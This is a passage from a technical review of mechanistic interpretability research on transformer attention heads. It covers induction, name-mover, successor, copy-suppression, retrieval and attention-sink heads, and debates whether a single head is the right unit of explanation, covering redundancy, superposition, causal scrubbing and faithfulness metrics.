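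Some exercises repeated the run backwards, but these produced almost no heads that copied in reverse. The order of processing may be part of the reason. The stream at "cat" can record that "the" came before it but not what comes after, so a head has no equivalent key for finding the token that came before "the". If so, the bias comes from the architecture, since the training data contained plenty of examples of reverse copying.

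For the token-loss difference, the mechanism, the changes in architecture and the ablations all support the 2022 claim in small attention-only models. In larger models, induction heads contribute, but nobody has shown that they account for most of the effect. Yin and Steinhardt's results also cast doubt on the claim in small models with MLP blocks. In models with fewer than 160 million weights, removing induction heads while keeping function vector heads reduced the token-loss difference no more than removing random heads. This could be because the remaining heads make up for the lost ones, as Singh and colleagues found they can, or because other parts of the network contribute to the effect.

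In large models, induction heads don't appear to account for most few-shot learning, at least when the heads are identified by literal copying. They matter when the prompt defines an arbitrary pattern and the answer is one of the labels in the prompt, as in Crosbie and Shutova's letter tasks. Function vector heads matter more when the model has to identify a familiar task and apply it to a new word. The models in these ablations had at most 20 billion weights, and the relative importance of the two kinds of head changed with size even within that range.

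## Other computations traced to attention heads

Induction heads copy from earlier text, and function vector heads encode the task a prompt sets. Researchers have also found heads that pick out a repeated name, count upwards, lower the score of a bad guess, fetch a fact from a long document, or do almost nothing. Computations that depend on attention's direct access to earlier tokens are better evidence about the transformer's inductive bias than those that a network without attention could do equally well.

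### Syntactic heads

Researchers named heads by function before anyone had described induction heads. In 2019, Clark and others studied BERT, a transformer that reads in both directions at once, and found heads that link verbs with their direct objects and nouns with their determiners. In the same year, Voita and others found heads in translation models that attend to a neighbouring word, to a grammatically related word or to rare words. They could remove most of the other heads with little loss of translation quality.

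Barez and colleagues place Clark's study among early work that visualised attention. Such work shows where a head attends, but not what the head outputs or whether the model depends on it. Voita's experiments with pruning heads came closer to a causal test. Later researchers usually tried to establish all three.

### Indirect object identification

In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small (12 layers of 12 heads) completes such sentences. Over 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference (the gap between the two names' scores) was 3.56, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other.

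A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Three main groups of heads carry out this rule:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream.
2. At the final "to", inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and pass on what they find there, which steers later heads away from "John".
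3. Also at "to", name mover heads attend to "Mary" and raise its score as the next word.

Wang and colleagues traced these connections with path patching, a more selective form of activation patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but changed what one head sent directly to a chosen later component, substituting the head's output on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell, that connection carried information the model needed.

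To find the duplicate-token heads, they patched the routes into the inhibition heads' values. Four heads had a clear effect. Two attended from the second "John" to the first, and did the same for repeated tokens in random sequences. The other two were induction heads, which attended to "went", the word after the first "John". Both pairs seem to send a position rather than a name. Patching in outputs that pointed to a different position reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. So the induction heads in this circuit supply a position, whereas induction heads usually predict the word they attend to.

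The four inhibition heads put, on average, 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". When Wang and colleagues patched the routes from these heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The inhibition heads send two signals, one for the repeated name and one for its position. Position matters more. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports a regression with a coefficient of 2.31 for position and 0.99 for the name.

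A made-up example shows why a change in the query is enough. The sentence has 14 tokens, counting the comma. Suppose a name mover gives an attention score of 4 to "Mary" and to both occurrences of "John", and 0 to everything else. "Mary" then gets about 0.31 of the attention, the same as each "John". If the inhibition heads lower both scores for "John" to 0, "Mary" gets 0.81.

In GPT-2 small, three name mover heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". Patching their direct routes to the output greatly reduced the logit difference. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors for many names through each head's OV part. More than 95% of the time, the input name was among the top five output tokens, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

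Identifying the indirect object takes more than one head. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* describes a one-layer model with a single head. With no earlier head to mark the repeated name, the model learned to copy names but gave each of the two names a probability of about 0.5.

### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

The full circuit consists of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, which fall into seven classes. Besides the three main groups and the induction heads, it includes previous-token heads, heads that lower the correct name's score, and backup heads that take over if the name movers fail.

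Wang and colleagues tested the circuit's faithfulness by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output on similar sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. This test left all the MLP blocks in place. Removing every MLP block after the first made the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads are not the whole mechanism.

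They also tested completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, then removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should do similar damage to both. That held for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets that left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the full model's original logit difference of 3.56. The model must therefore have other ways of doing the task.

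The circuit did help predict a mistake. It finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, so a second mention of "Mary" should interfere with it. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

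Later work recovered part of the circuit from the weights alone. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measured how much the 64 directions one head writes to overlap with the 64 a later head reads from. The score runs from 0 to 64, and two random sets of directions in GPT-2 small would score about 5.3. One of the highest scores for queries linked an inhibition head to a name mover, consistent with Wang and colleagues' experiments. This link is independent support for the circuit, though overlapping weights don't show that a model uses the connection on a given sentence. The measure also identified related heads in two other models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B.

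### The same task in larger models

Larger models can do the task, but different kinds of head matter in different models. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested three models with about a billion active weights. OLMoE has 7 billion in all but uses only some of them for each token. Xu selected heads by where they attended, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the change in how often the right name was the model's top prediction, in percentage points:

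| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Inhibition pattern | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Name mover pattern | +7 | −17 | −18 |

Previous-token heads mattered most in Pythia, inhibition heads in OLMo, and name movers in OLMoE. The Pythia heads that attended to the right name did not seem to help. Attention patterns are therefore a poor guide to what a model relies on, which also weakens the early case for syntactic heads.

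The table understates how much of the original circuit survives. When Xu removed Pythia's name mover and inhibition heads together, accuracy fell to 37.6% and the model favored the wrong name. In OLMoE, removing the inhibition heads left the top prediction almost unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. Xu also chose the heads without checking what they write, so some of the "name movers" may not copy names. The three models differ in training data as well as design, and with only one copy of each, we can't tell which difference matters.

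Xu reports that a GPT-2 with 124 million weights gets only 13% of these sentences right, and concludes that models of that size can't do the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), however, measured 79.7% for GPT-2 small. The scores probably differ because the two papers tested different models. Xu's companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), lists a GPT-2 retrained on another collection of web text.

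Evidence at 7 billion weights is harder to interpret. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, in which groups of heads share the same keys and values. Removing a single head reduced the logit difference by at least 80% in all three Qwen2.5 models, while the same reduction in Pythia models required removing two to five heads. Venkatesh attributes this difference to the shared keys and values, but the two families also differ in training.

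In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the crucial head was in the first layer. A head there can't use the output of any earlier head, so it can't be a name mover that relies on inhibition heads. Removing it may simply corrupt the input to every later layer. Venkatesh's control, removing a head from a middle layer, doesn't rule this out.

### Successor heads

A successor head turns a token into the next one in its sequence, so that "Monday" raises the score of "Tuesday" and "3" raises the score of "4". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, defined these heads by what they write, whatever they attend to in a particular prompt. They took each token's embedding E, passed it through the model's first MLP block, and then through the head's OV part and the final output matrix:

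$$\text{scores} = W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(E)$$

The result is the direct effect the head would have on every possible next token if it attended only to the token being tested. For "Monday", the head passes if "Tuesday" gets a higher score than any other day. Gould and colleagues ran this test on eight kinds of sequence, including numbers up to 200, months and letters. A successor head is one that passes for more than half the tokens. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion weights. These heads also helped the models predict ordinary text, such as the next number in a numbered list.

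One head can handle several kinds of sequence because the model represents them in a similar way. In Pythia-1.4B, the vector for "February" is roughly the sum of a part that means "second" and a part that means "month". Gould and colleagues learned to separate the two parts without using Roman numerals, then took the number part from a Roman numeral and combined it with another kind of sequence. "VI" combined with months gave "June", and with number words gave "six". The only systematic errors were for "I", "V" and "X", which the model treated as the 9th, 22nd and 24th letters of the alphabet.

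The last digit has its own representation too. One feature was active for "2", "32" and "172", as well as for "second" and "February". A simple classifier trained to read the last digit from the vectors for numerals gave the right digit for 94 of 102 tokens from the other sequences. But when Gould and colleagues assembled vectors from parts and gave them to the head, it did not always produce the right successor, so their separation of the parts was imperfect.

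Xu's 2026 tests on five-item sequences don't settle whether larger models rely on successor heads. Xu chose heads that attended strongly to the current token, which differs from Gould's definition of a successor head. In OLMo, removing five of these heads lowered accuracy by 81 percentage points, but removing random heads from the same layer lowered it by an average of 58. In OLMoE, removing the chosen heads had little effect, and removing previous-token heads had the largest effect.

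The step from "Monday" to "Tuesday" is a fixed mapping from one vector to another, which an MLP or a recurrent network could also learn without attention. Attention fetches the token from wherever it is in the prompt. Successor heads are therefore good evidence that heads can have a recognisable function, but weak evidence that attention changes which functions a network learns easily.

### Copy suppression

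Heads that copy earlier words can make repetition too likely. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict "love" again. Head 7 of layer 10 (written 10.7) attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, argue that this is the head's main function on all kinds of text. This function explains why Wang and colleagues had found that 10.7 lowers the right answer's score. The name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the sentence, so 10.7 suppresses it.

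McDougall and colleagues tested the two halves of the head separately:

- For the QK part, they used a query that represented a prediction of one token, and compared it with keys for every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match was the predicted token itself.
- For the OV part, they computed what the head writes when it attends to each token. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell most.

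These tests use idealised inputs, so they also measured how much of the head's effect on real text the mechanism explains. They replaced most of what the head does with averages. They kept only its output from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from that output only the part that lowered the same token's score. With D for the average change in the model's predictions (measured as KL divergence), the share explained is

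$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{whole head averaged}}}$$

If the head did nothing but copy suppression, the numerator would be zero and the share would be 100%, but the result was 76.9%. Most of the loss came from restricting what the head writes. That restriction alone kept 81.1% of the effect, while restricting only where the head reads from kept 95.2%.

This is unusually strong evidence for a single head, because it covers varied web text rather than one type of sentence. The explanation still leaves out about a quarter of the head's direct effect, and McDougall and colleagues can't say exactly when the head acts or how strongly. In 2026, Yamagiwa and colleagues found a strong link in the weights between head 10.7 and head 11.10, which also makes the right name less likely. Both results are from GPT-2 small, so they don't show whether larger models have similar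 heads.

### Retrieval heads

A user who asks a question about a long document needs the model to find one passage and repeat part of it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that do this. They hid a short sentence, such as one about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, at different places in unrelated text of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and then asked about it. A head gets credit for a token when the model outputs that token and the head is attending most strongly to the same token in the hidden sentence. If k is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and g the set for which the head gets credit, then

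$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{|g \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that gets credit for nine of ten tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model and called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. About 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold, and between 45% and 73% scored zero. The models came from four families and included Yi-34B and Mixtral 8x7B.

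The causal experiment switched off the highest-scoring heads and used new hidden sentences. With 50 heads off, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 on the test. Switching off random heads did much less harm. With some retrieval heads off, a model might mention the sandwich but omit the park. With more off, it gave a fluent but invented answer, such as going to the beach.

Outside this artificial test, switching off retrieval heads in Mistral-7B also lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. Switching them off made little difference when the model answered knowledge or mathematics questions immediately, but did much more harm when the model wrote out its reasoning first. This fits the state-tracking experiments, in which transformers learned much more easily if they could write down running totals and look them up.

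Extra training doesn't seem to create retrieval heads. Models adapted for longer texts or for chat used largely the same ones as the originals, with correlations above 0.8 between their scores. Across model families the correlation was below 0.1, but that comparison means little because there is no reason for head 5 in one model to correspond to head 5 in another. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu trained the same 51-million-weight model six times on text that sometimes contained a code word to recall later. All six copies learned to recall the word, but each used different heads. In one copy, removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four others from that layer had no effect.

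Later work extends the idea to larger models and other languages. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports a related type of head, the retrieval-transition head, in a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 and a 42-billion-weight Phi-3.5. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses Wu and colleagues' score to choose which heads to optimise for long texts.

Retrieval heads have the clearest bearing on inductive bias of any in this group. They copy exact passages from far back in a text, which Jelassi and colleagues found hard for networks with a fixed-size state. The score used to identify them counts only literal copying, so it can miss heads that retrieve a passage's meaning for the model to paraphrase.

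### Recalling facts about a subject

Some answers have to come from the weights because the prompt doesn't contain them. "Beats Music is owned by" should lead to "Apple". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this process in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion), using about 1,200 prompts per model that it had completed correctly. They describe three steps:

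1. Early MLP blocks add information about Beats Music to the stream at the last token of its name.
2. Attention carries the relation, "is owned by", to the last position in the prompt.
3. In later layers, heads at the last position attend to the subject and write "Apple".

To find where the information moves, they blocked attention from the last position to the subject's tokens over several neighbouring layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the last position before the information about the subject does.

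They decoded the stream at the end of the subject's name into its 50 most likely tokens to find where the model gets its information about the subject. In later layers, nearly half of these tokens were words associated with the subject on Wikipedia. Cancelling the early MLP updates in GPT-2 XL lowered that share by about 88%, while cancelling the attention updates lowered it by less than 30%.

In the last step, at least one attention layer in GPT-2 XL wrote an update whose top token was the final answer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Yet when Geva and colleagues decoded the subject's own vector, the same answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so the heads must select the relevant fact from many others. Some heads also seem to store facts. In 30.2% of the cases where attention wrote the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head's OV part mapped one of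 the subject's tokens directly to the answer, ranking it among the top ten outputs.

Later comparisons suggest that the division of factual recall between MLPs and attention depends on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLPs are important in GPT-style models, but found that attention mattered more in models based on Qwen. In Venkatesh's tests, removing one head cut Qwen2.5's accuracy on facts by at least 80%. The same loss in Pythia-6.9B required removing 93 heads on easy facts that all the Pythia models could recall, but only four on the larger set of facts that Pythia-6.9B could recall.

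The single head in the two larger Qwen2.5 models was in the first layer, long before the steps that Geva and colleagues describe. Qwen2.5 may recall facts in another way, or removing that head may stop the model from recognising the subject at all. The broader finding that Qwen relies more on attention doesn't depend on this result, and it means that the account from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J doesn't apply to all transformers.

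### Attention sinks

Many heads put much of their attention on the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to one, so when no token has useful information for the head, the weight goes to the first one. If that token's value vector is close to zero, this adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

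*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that the sink then works as a gate. Write aᵢ₁ for the weight on the first token, and âᵢⱼ for the weights on the other tokens after rescaling them to sum to one. With v₁ ≈ 0, the head's output is

$$\text{out}_i \approx (1 - a_{i1})\; W_O \sum_{j=2}^{i} \hat{a}_{ij}\, v_j$$

If a head puts 95% of its attention on the first token, its output is a twentieth of what it would otherwise be. A standard attention head has no explicit gate like an LSTM's, but it can learn to use this attention sink as one.

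*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google model, that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. When the researchers removed the special token that marks the start of the text, Gemma's attention became much more evenly spread. Wu and colleagues had found that retrieval heads also attended mainly to the first token when the model made up an answer instead of finding the hidden sentence.

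Sinks are very common in current designs, though the measured share of heads depends on the definition. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu reports that the first token is the main target of at least 70% of heads in Pythia 410M and several models with about a billion active weights, while the companion paper gives a range of 43% to 78%. A head counts if it gives the first token at least 30 times the attention that token would get if attention were spread equally. In a text of 256 tokens, that is about 12%, so a head can qualify and still give most of its attention to other tokens. Xu found no such heads in the first two layers, although the apostrophe head in Gemma shows that a first-layer head can also use the sink.

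Measurements of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B support the view that a head can have a sink and still do useful work. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured attention on passages from four novels and concluded that every head needs a sink. For nearly half of the heads, the main target apart from the sink was text far back in the passage. A third of the heads accounted for half of the attention that did not go to sinks.

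A head that does nothing at one position may still be useful at others. But *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that heads specialised in attending to the sink are often redundant, and investigates whether developers can remove them. It also notes that removing the first token can badly damage a model trained to rely on it. There is some dispute about whether sinks are always empty. *BOS Summary* (2026), which concerns models that process both images and text, cites a recent analysis in which the sink carries global information that affects the output. The gate explanation holds only to the extent that the sink's value vector is close to zero.

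### The evidence for each kind of head

The strength of the evidence varies widely, and the most detailed explanations come from the smallest models. The last column gives the largest model in which researchers tested the computation itself. For inhibition and name mover heads, it gives the largest model in which they removed heads with the matching attention pattern.

| Head type | Computation | Strongest evidence | Largest model tested |
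| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syntactic | Links grammatically related words | Attention patterns, and pruning in translation models | BERT |
| Duplicate-token | Marks where a repeated word first occurred | Path patching into inhibition heads | GPT-2 small |
| Inhibition | Steers later heads away from a repeated name | Path patching into name movers' queries | OLMoE 1B-7B |
| Name mover | Copies the remaining name to the output | Path patching to the output, and a copying test on the weights | OLMoE 1B-7B |
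| Successor | Maps a token to the next in its sequence | Outputs computed from the weights | 12 billion weights |
| Copy suppression | Lowers the score of a predicted token that is already in the text | Copy suppression alone keeps 76.9% of the head's direct effect | GPT-2 small |
| Retrieval | Copies a relevant passage from a long prompt | Switching heads off prevents retrieval | Yi-34B and Mixtral 8x7B |
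| Factual recall | Selects one fact about a subject and writes it at the last position | Blocking attention to the subject | GPT-J (6 billion weights) |
| Attention sink | Leaves the stream almost unchanged | Near-zero value vectors, and removal of the first token | Gemma 7B |

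## Whether a single head is the right unit of explanation

Despite names such as "name mover" and "induction head", an attention head often has more than one function, and the model often does not rely on that head alone for the function it is named after. Other heads may take over when researchers remove one, and several heads may share a function that none of them performs alone. The tests that researchers use to confirm a head's role can also give different results depending on small choices in the method.

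### Redundancy and backup heads

In 2019, Michel and others found that they could remove many heads from trained transformers with little drop in performance. Some of those heads may have done almost nothing, like a head that attends mainly to an attention sink. Others may have been useful until the researchers removed them and the rest of the network compensated.

Backup heads, such as the backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, make an ablation understate what a head does. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A backup head adds 0.5 while the name mover is working, and 2.5 when it isn't:

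| Heads removed | Logit difference | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.5 | 0 |
| Name mover | 2.5 | 1 |
| Backup head | 3 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 3.5 |

Removing only the name mover makes it look a third as important as it is. The losses from removing each head separately add up to 1.5, but removing both together causes a loss of 3.5.

A model can also compensate without a second head that copies the name. If removing the name movers makes the model predict "Mary" less strongly, copy suppression heads have less to suppress, so the score for "Mary" falls by less than the name movers had contributed.

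Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring only what a head sends directly to the output, which excludes any changes in later heads. They can also remove heads in groups, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, so nobody can test every group of even moderate size.

Redundancy is a reason to doubt that a model depends on a particular head, but not a reason to doubt that the head performs the function it is named for. Singh and colleagues' small transformers did not need their strongest induction head, but it was still fair to call it an induction head.

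### Several jobs in one head, and one job across several

Superposition is one possible reason a single head can respond to several unrelated things. It is the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, as long as few are active at once. In attention superposition, a model may similarly learn more attention rules than it has heads by spreading some rules over several heads.

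For example, suppose "France" appears early in a text, and the model should predict "Paris" after "capital", "French" after "language" and "euro" after "currency". A single head can't do this by attending to "France", because its OV part produces the same vector for "France" whatever the current word is. The current word changes only how much weight the head gives that vector.

Two heads can implement all three rules. When head 1 attends to "France", it adds 2 to the score of "Paris", −2 to "French" and 1 to "euro". When head 2 attends to "France", it adds −2, 2 and 1 to the same scores. A head that isn't attending to "France" attends to a sink and adds nothing.

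| Current word | Heads attending to "France" | "Paris" | "French" | "euro" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| capital | 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| language | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| currency | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Neither head contains the rule for "currency". Someone who studied only head 1 would conclude that it predicts "Paris", and would be puzzled that it also attends to "France" from "currency". Removing head 1 would make the model answer "French" for "currency".

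The sum of the two outputs for "currency" raises only "euro", so a method that examines the sum could find the rule that a head-by-head analysis misses. Researchers have tried this with sparse autoencoders, small two-layer networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. In 2024, Krzyzanowski and others used them to survey the heads of GPT-2 small, and concluded that most of those heads do several unrelated things. Their labels for individual heads are less certain. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) uses these labels only as a rough guide, and one that it uses, "particle/pronoun bigram" for head 9.4, has a confidence of 5 out of 10.

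Sparse autoencoders also lose information. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment that replaced internal vectors in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million directions. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. The directions also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on general text usually had no good direction for refusing a harmful request, while those trained on chats did. So the method doesn't yet give a set of natural units that could replace heads.

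A dictionary for a head's output also doesn't explain where the head attends. For that, researchers can write the vectors at both positions as sums of features. If the current position has features $d_a$ with strengths $f_a$, and an earlier position has features $d_b$ with strengths $g_b$, the attention score before scaling is

$$q \cdot k = \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\; d_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_b$$

In an induction head, a large term might pair "the current token is 'the'" with "the token before this one was 'the'". A head with several functions would have large terms for several unrelated pairs. Researchers at Anthropic published work in 2025 that explains attention through such feature pairs. The number of terms is a difficulty, since even 50 active features at each position give 2,500 pairs.

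Defenders of studying heads accept that attention superposition probably happens, but they expect that in a model with enough capacity, a separate head will implement each of the most important attention rules. They also argue that a head with one main function is a good enough unit for most purposes, because its minor functions interfere only slightly with analysis of the main one. This is plausible for previous-token heads, whose behaviour is easy to recognise. But the evidence that induction heads mostly do induction comes largely from informal inspection of many texts, and it is hard to tell a head with one function from a head with one strong function and several weak ones.

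### How much of an induction head the simple story explains

Even when a head has one main function, the usual description of it may be too simple. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and others at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, measures how much a description leaves out. If the description implies that some input to a component doesn't matter, researchers replace that input with its value on an unrelated text. If the description is complete, the model's loss should not increase.

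Researchers applied the method to two induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. They measured the loss after tokens for which induction is usually helpful. The full model's loss was 0.160. When the two heads received an unrelated text, it rose to 0.213, so the heads were worth 0.053. The share of this that a description recovers is

$$\frac{L_{\text{heads scrubbed}} - L_{\text{description tested}}}{L_{\text{heads scrubbed}} - L_{\text{full model}}} = \frac{0.213 - L_{\text{description tested}}}{0.053}$$

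In the standard story, an induction head's query and value come from token embeddings, and its key comes from a previous-token head. The researchers tested each part separately and then all of them together:

| Restriction | Share recovered |
| --- | --- |
| Values come only from token embeddings | 90% |
| Keys come only from the previous-token head | 79% |
| Queries come only from token embeddings | 51% |
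| All three at once | 35% |

With all three restrictions in place, the loss was about 0.194, closer to the loss without working induction heads than to the full model's.

Relaxing the description step by step increased recovery. Including the average effect of every first-layer head raised it to 62%, and letting queries and keys also draw on the last three tokens raised it to 76%. Recovery reached 86% when the description allowed for first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token, and 89% when it also covered places where the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after a quotation mark.

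The 35% score doesn't rule out induction, because the better descriptions are still recognisably about it. If someone calls a neuron in an image model a golden retriever detector and later finds that it responds to floppy ears on any dog, the first description was wrong, but the neuron still has one job. Defenders of induction heads made this argument, adding that they had always expected some heads to match more than one token. A critic who had cited the scrubbing results as evidence that heads do several jobs accepted that they don't bear on that question. The results do show that people can find the right head and still have much of its mechanism wrong. Recovery was also lower when the researchers measured the loss on all tokens, so even the 89% figure applies only to text that suits induction.

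Induction heads in a larger model also differ from one another. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row and looked at induction heads in layer 15. One mostly attended to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third spread its attention about equally over all of them. A fourth did much the same but also attended to surrounding tokens. When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the words of the third repetition, the last two heads almost stopped attending to it.

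Saanum and Schulz then made three scrambled versions of the phrase and presented each three times in a mixed order. Most of the heads came to attend more to earlier copies of the same version. One attended evenly across versions for the first three phrases and became selective only afterwards, which the researchers take as a sign of learning within the prompt. Part of this may have a simpler explanation, since a head that matches two or three tokens would automatically attend more to the same version, but only once that version has appeared. The experiment recorded only where the heads attended, so it doesn't establish that the differences affect the model's predictions.

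### Faithfulness scores depend on the method

Wang and colleagues measured the indirect object circuit's faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that it keeps, at 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with several reasonable methods and got very different scores.

Ablation methods differ in what they remove and what they replace it with. Node ablation replaces everything a head outputs, while edge ablation replaces only what it sends to one chosen component. The replacement can be zero, an average over other prompts, or the output on one other prompt. Researchers can also ablate at every position or only at positions the circuit doesn't specify. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination.

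Wang and colleagues used node ablation with averages. With edge ablation at the specified positions, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because edge ablation best matches the original claim, which was about connections between heads. Scores were lower when the replacement values came from a single prompt or when the ablation covered every position.

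A circuit's score even depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after they are turned into percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Taking a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. If the full model's difference on some prompt is only 0.01, a circuit that reaches 1 scores 10,000% on that prompt. In the real data, some prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, and many others were far from 100%. A circuit can therefore have a good average while exaggerating the behaviour on some prompts and failing on others.

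The choice of ablation can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer whose weights came from a known program, so they already knew how it worked. The transformer outputs the proportion of the tokens so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only position information, which is the same for every input. Replacing that connection's signal with the signal from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, but replacing it with zero breaks the program.

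Zero ablation and ablation with averages or other prompts can give different results, and both are right because they answer different questions. Zero ablation identifies everything the model needs, including what it needs for every input, while the other methods identify what distinguishes one input from another. When the task is to predict an indirect object, zero ablation would include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and averages over similar sentences would leave that out. A faithfulness score means little unless the researcher says which question it is meant to answer.

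### Statistical tests of circuits

A score is easier to interpret next to the scores of other possible circuits. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for this and applied them to six published circuits. They started with three strict criteria:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit is about as likely to outscore the full model as the reverse. Shi and colleagues allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
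- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt is unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
- **Minimality:** the circuit contains no connection that matters as little as one added at random.

Two of the six circuits came from transformers with hand-compiled weights, and both passed every test. The other four came from trained models. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The greater-than circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

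| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction | Small transformer | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring | Small transformer | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The failures on equivalence are weaker evidence against the circuits than they seem, because the test counts how often a circuit outscores the full model and ignores by how much. A circuit that scored 1% below the full model on every prompt would fail. Passing equivalence or independence is also limited evidence for a circuit, since it only means that the data didn't show a violation, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss one.

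Minimality is more informative about individual heads. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. A connection's inclusion in a published circuit is therefore weak evidence that it matters.

Looser tests, which compared each circuit with 100 random ones, were more favourable. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the full model's connections. Removing any of the four circuits also did more damage than removing a random set of the same size from the rest of the model. But for the two GPT-2 circuits, with one kind of ablation, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. This did not happen with zero ablation, so the amount of damage is an unreliable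 measure of a circuit's quality unless other tests support it.

### Circuits in different model families

Most of these tests used small models, and many researchers expect larger models to spread a computation over more heads. Venkatesh argues that the type of attention matters more than size. For each model, he removed heads in order of importance until performance had fallen by 80%, and counted them. On repeated random tokens, a test of induction, the counts were:

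| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
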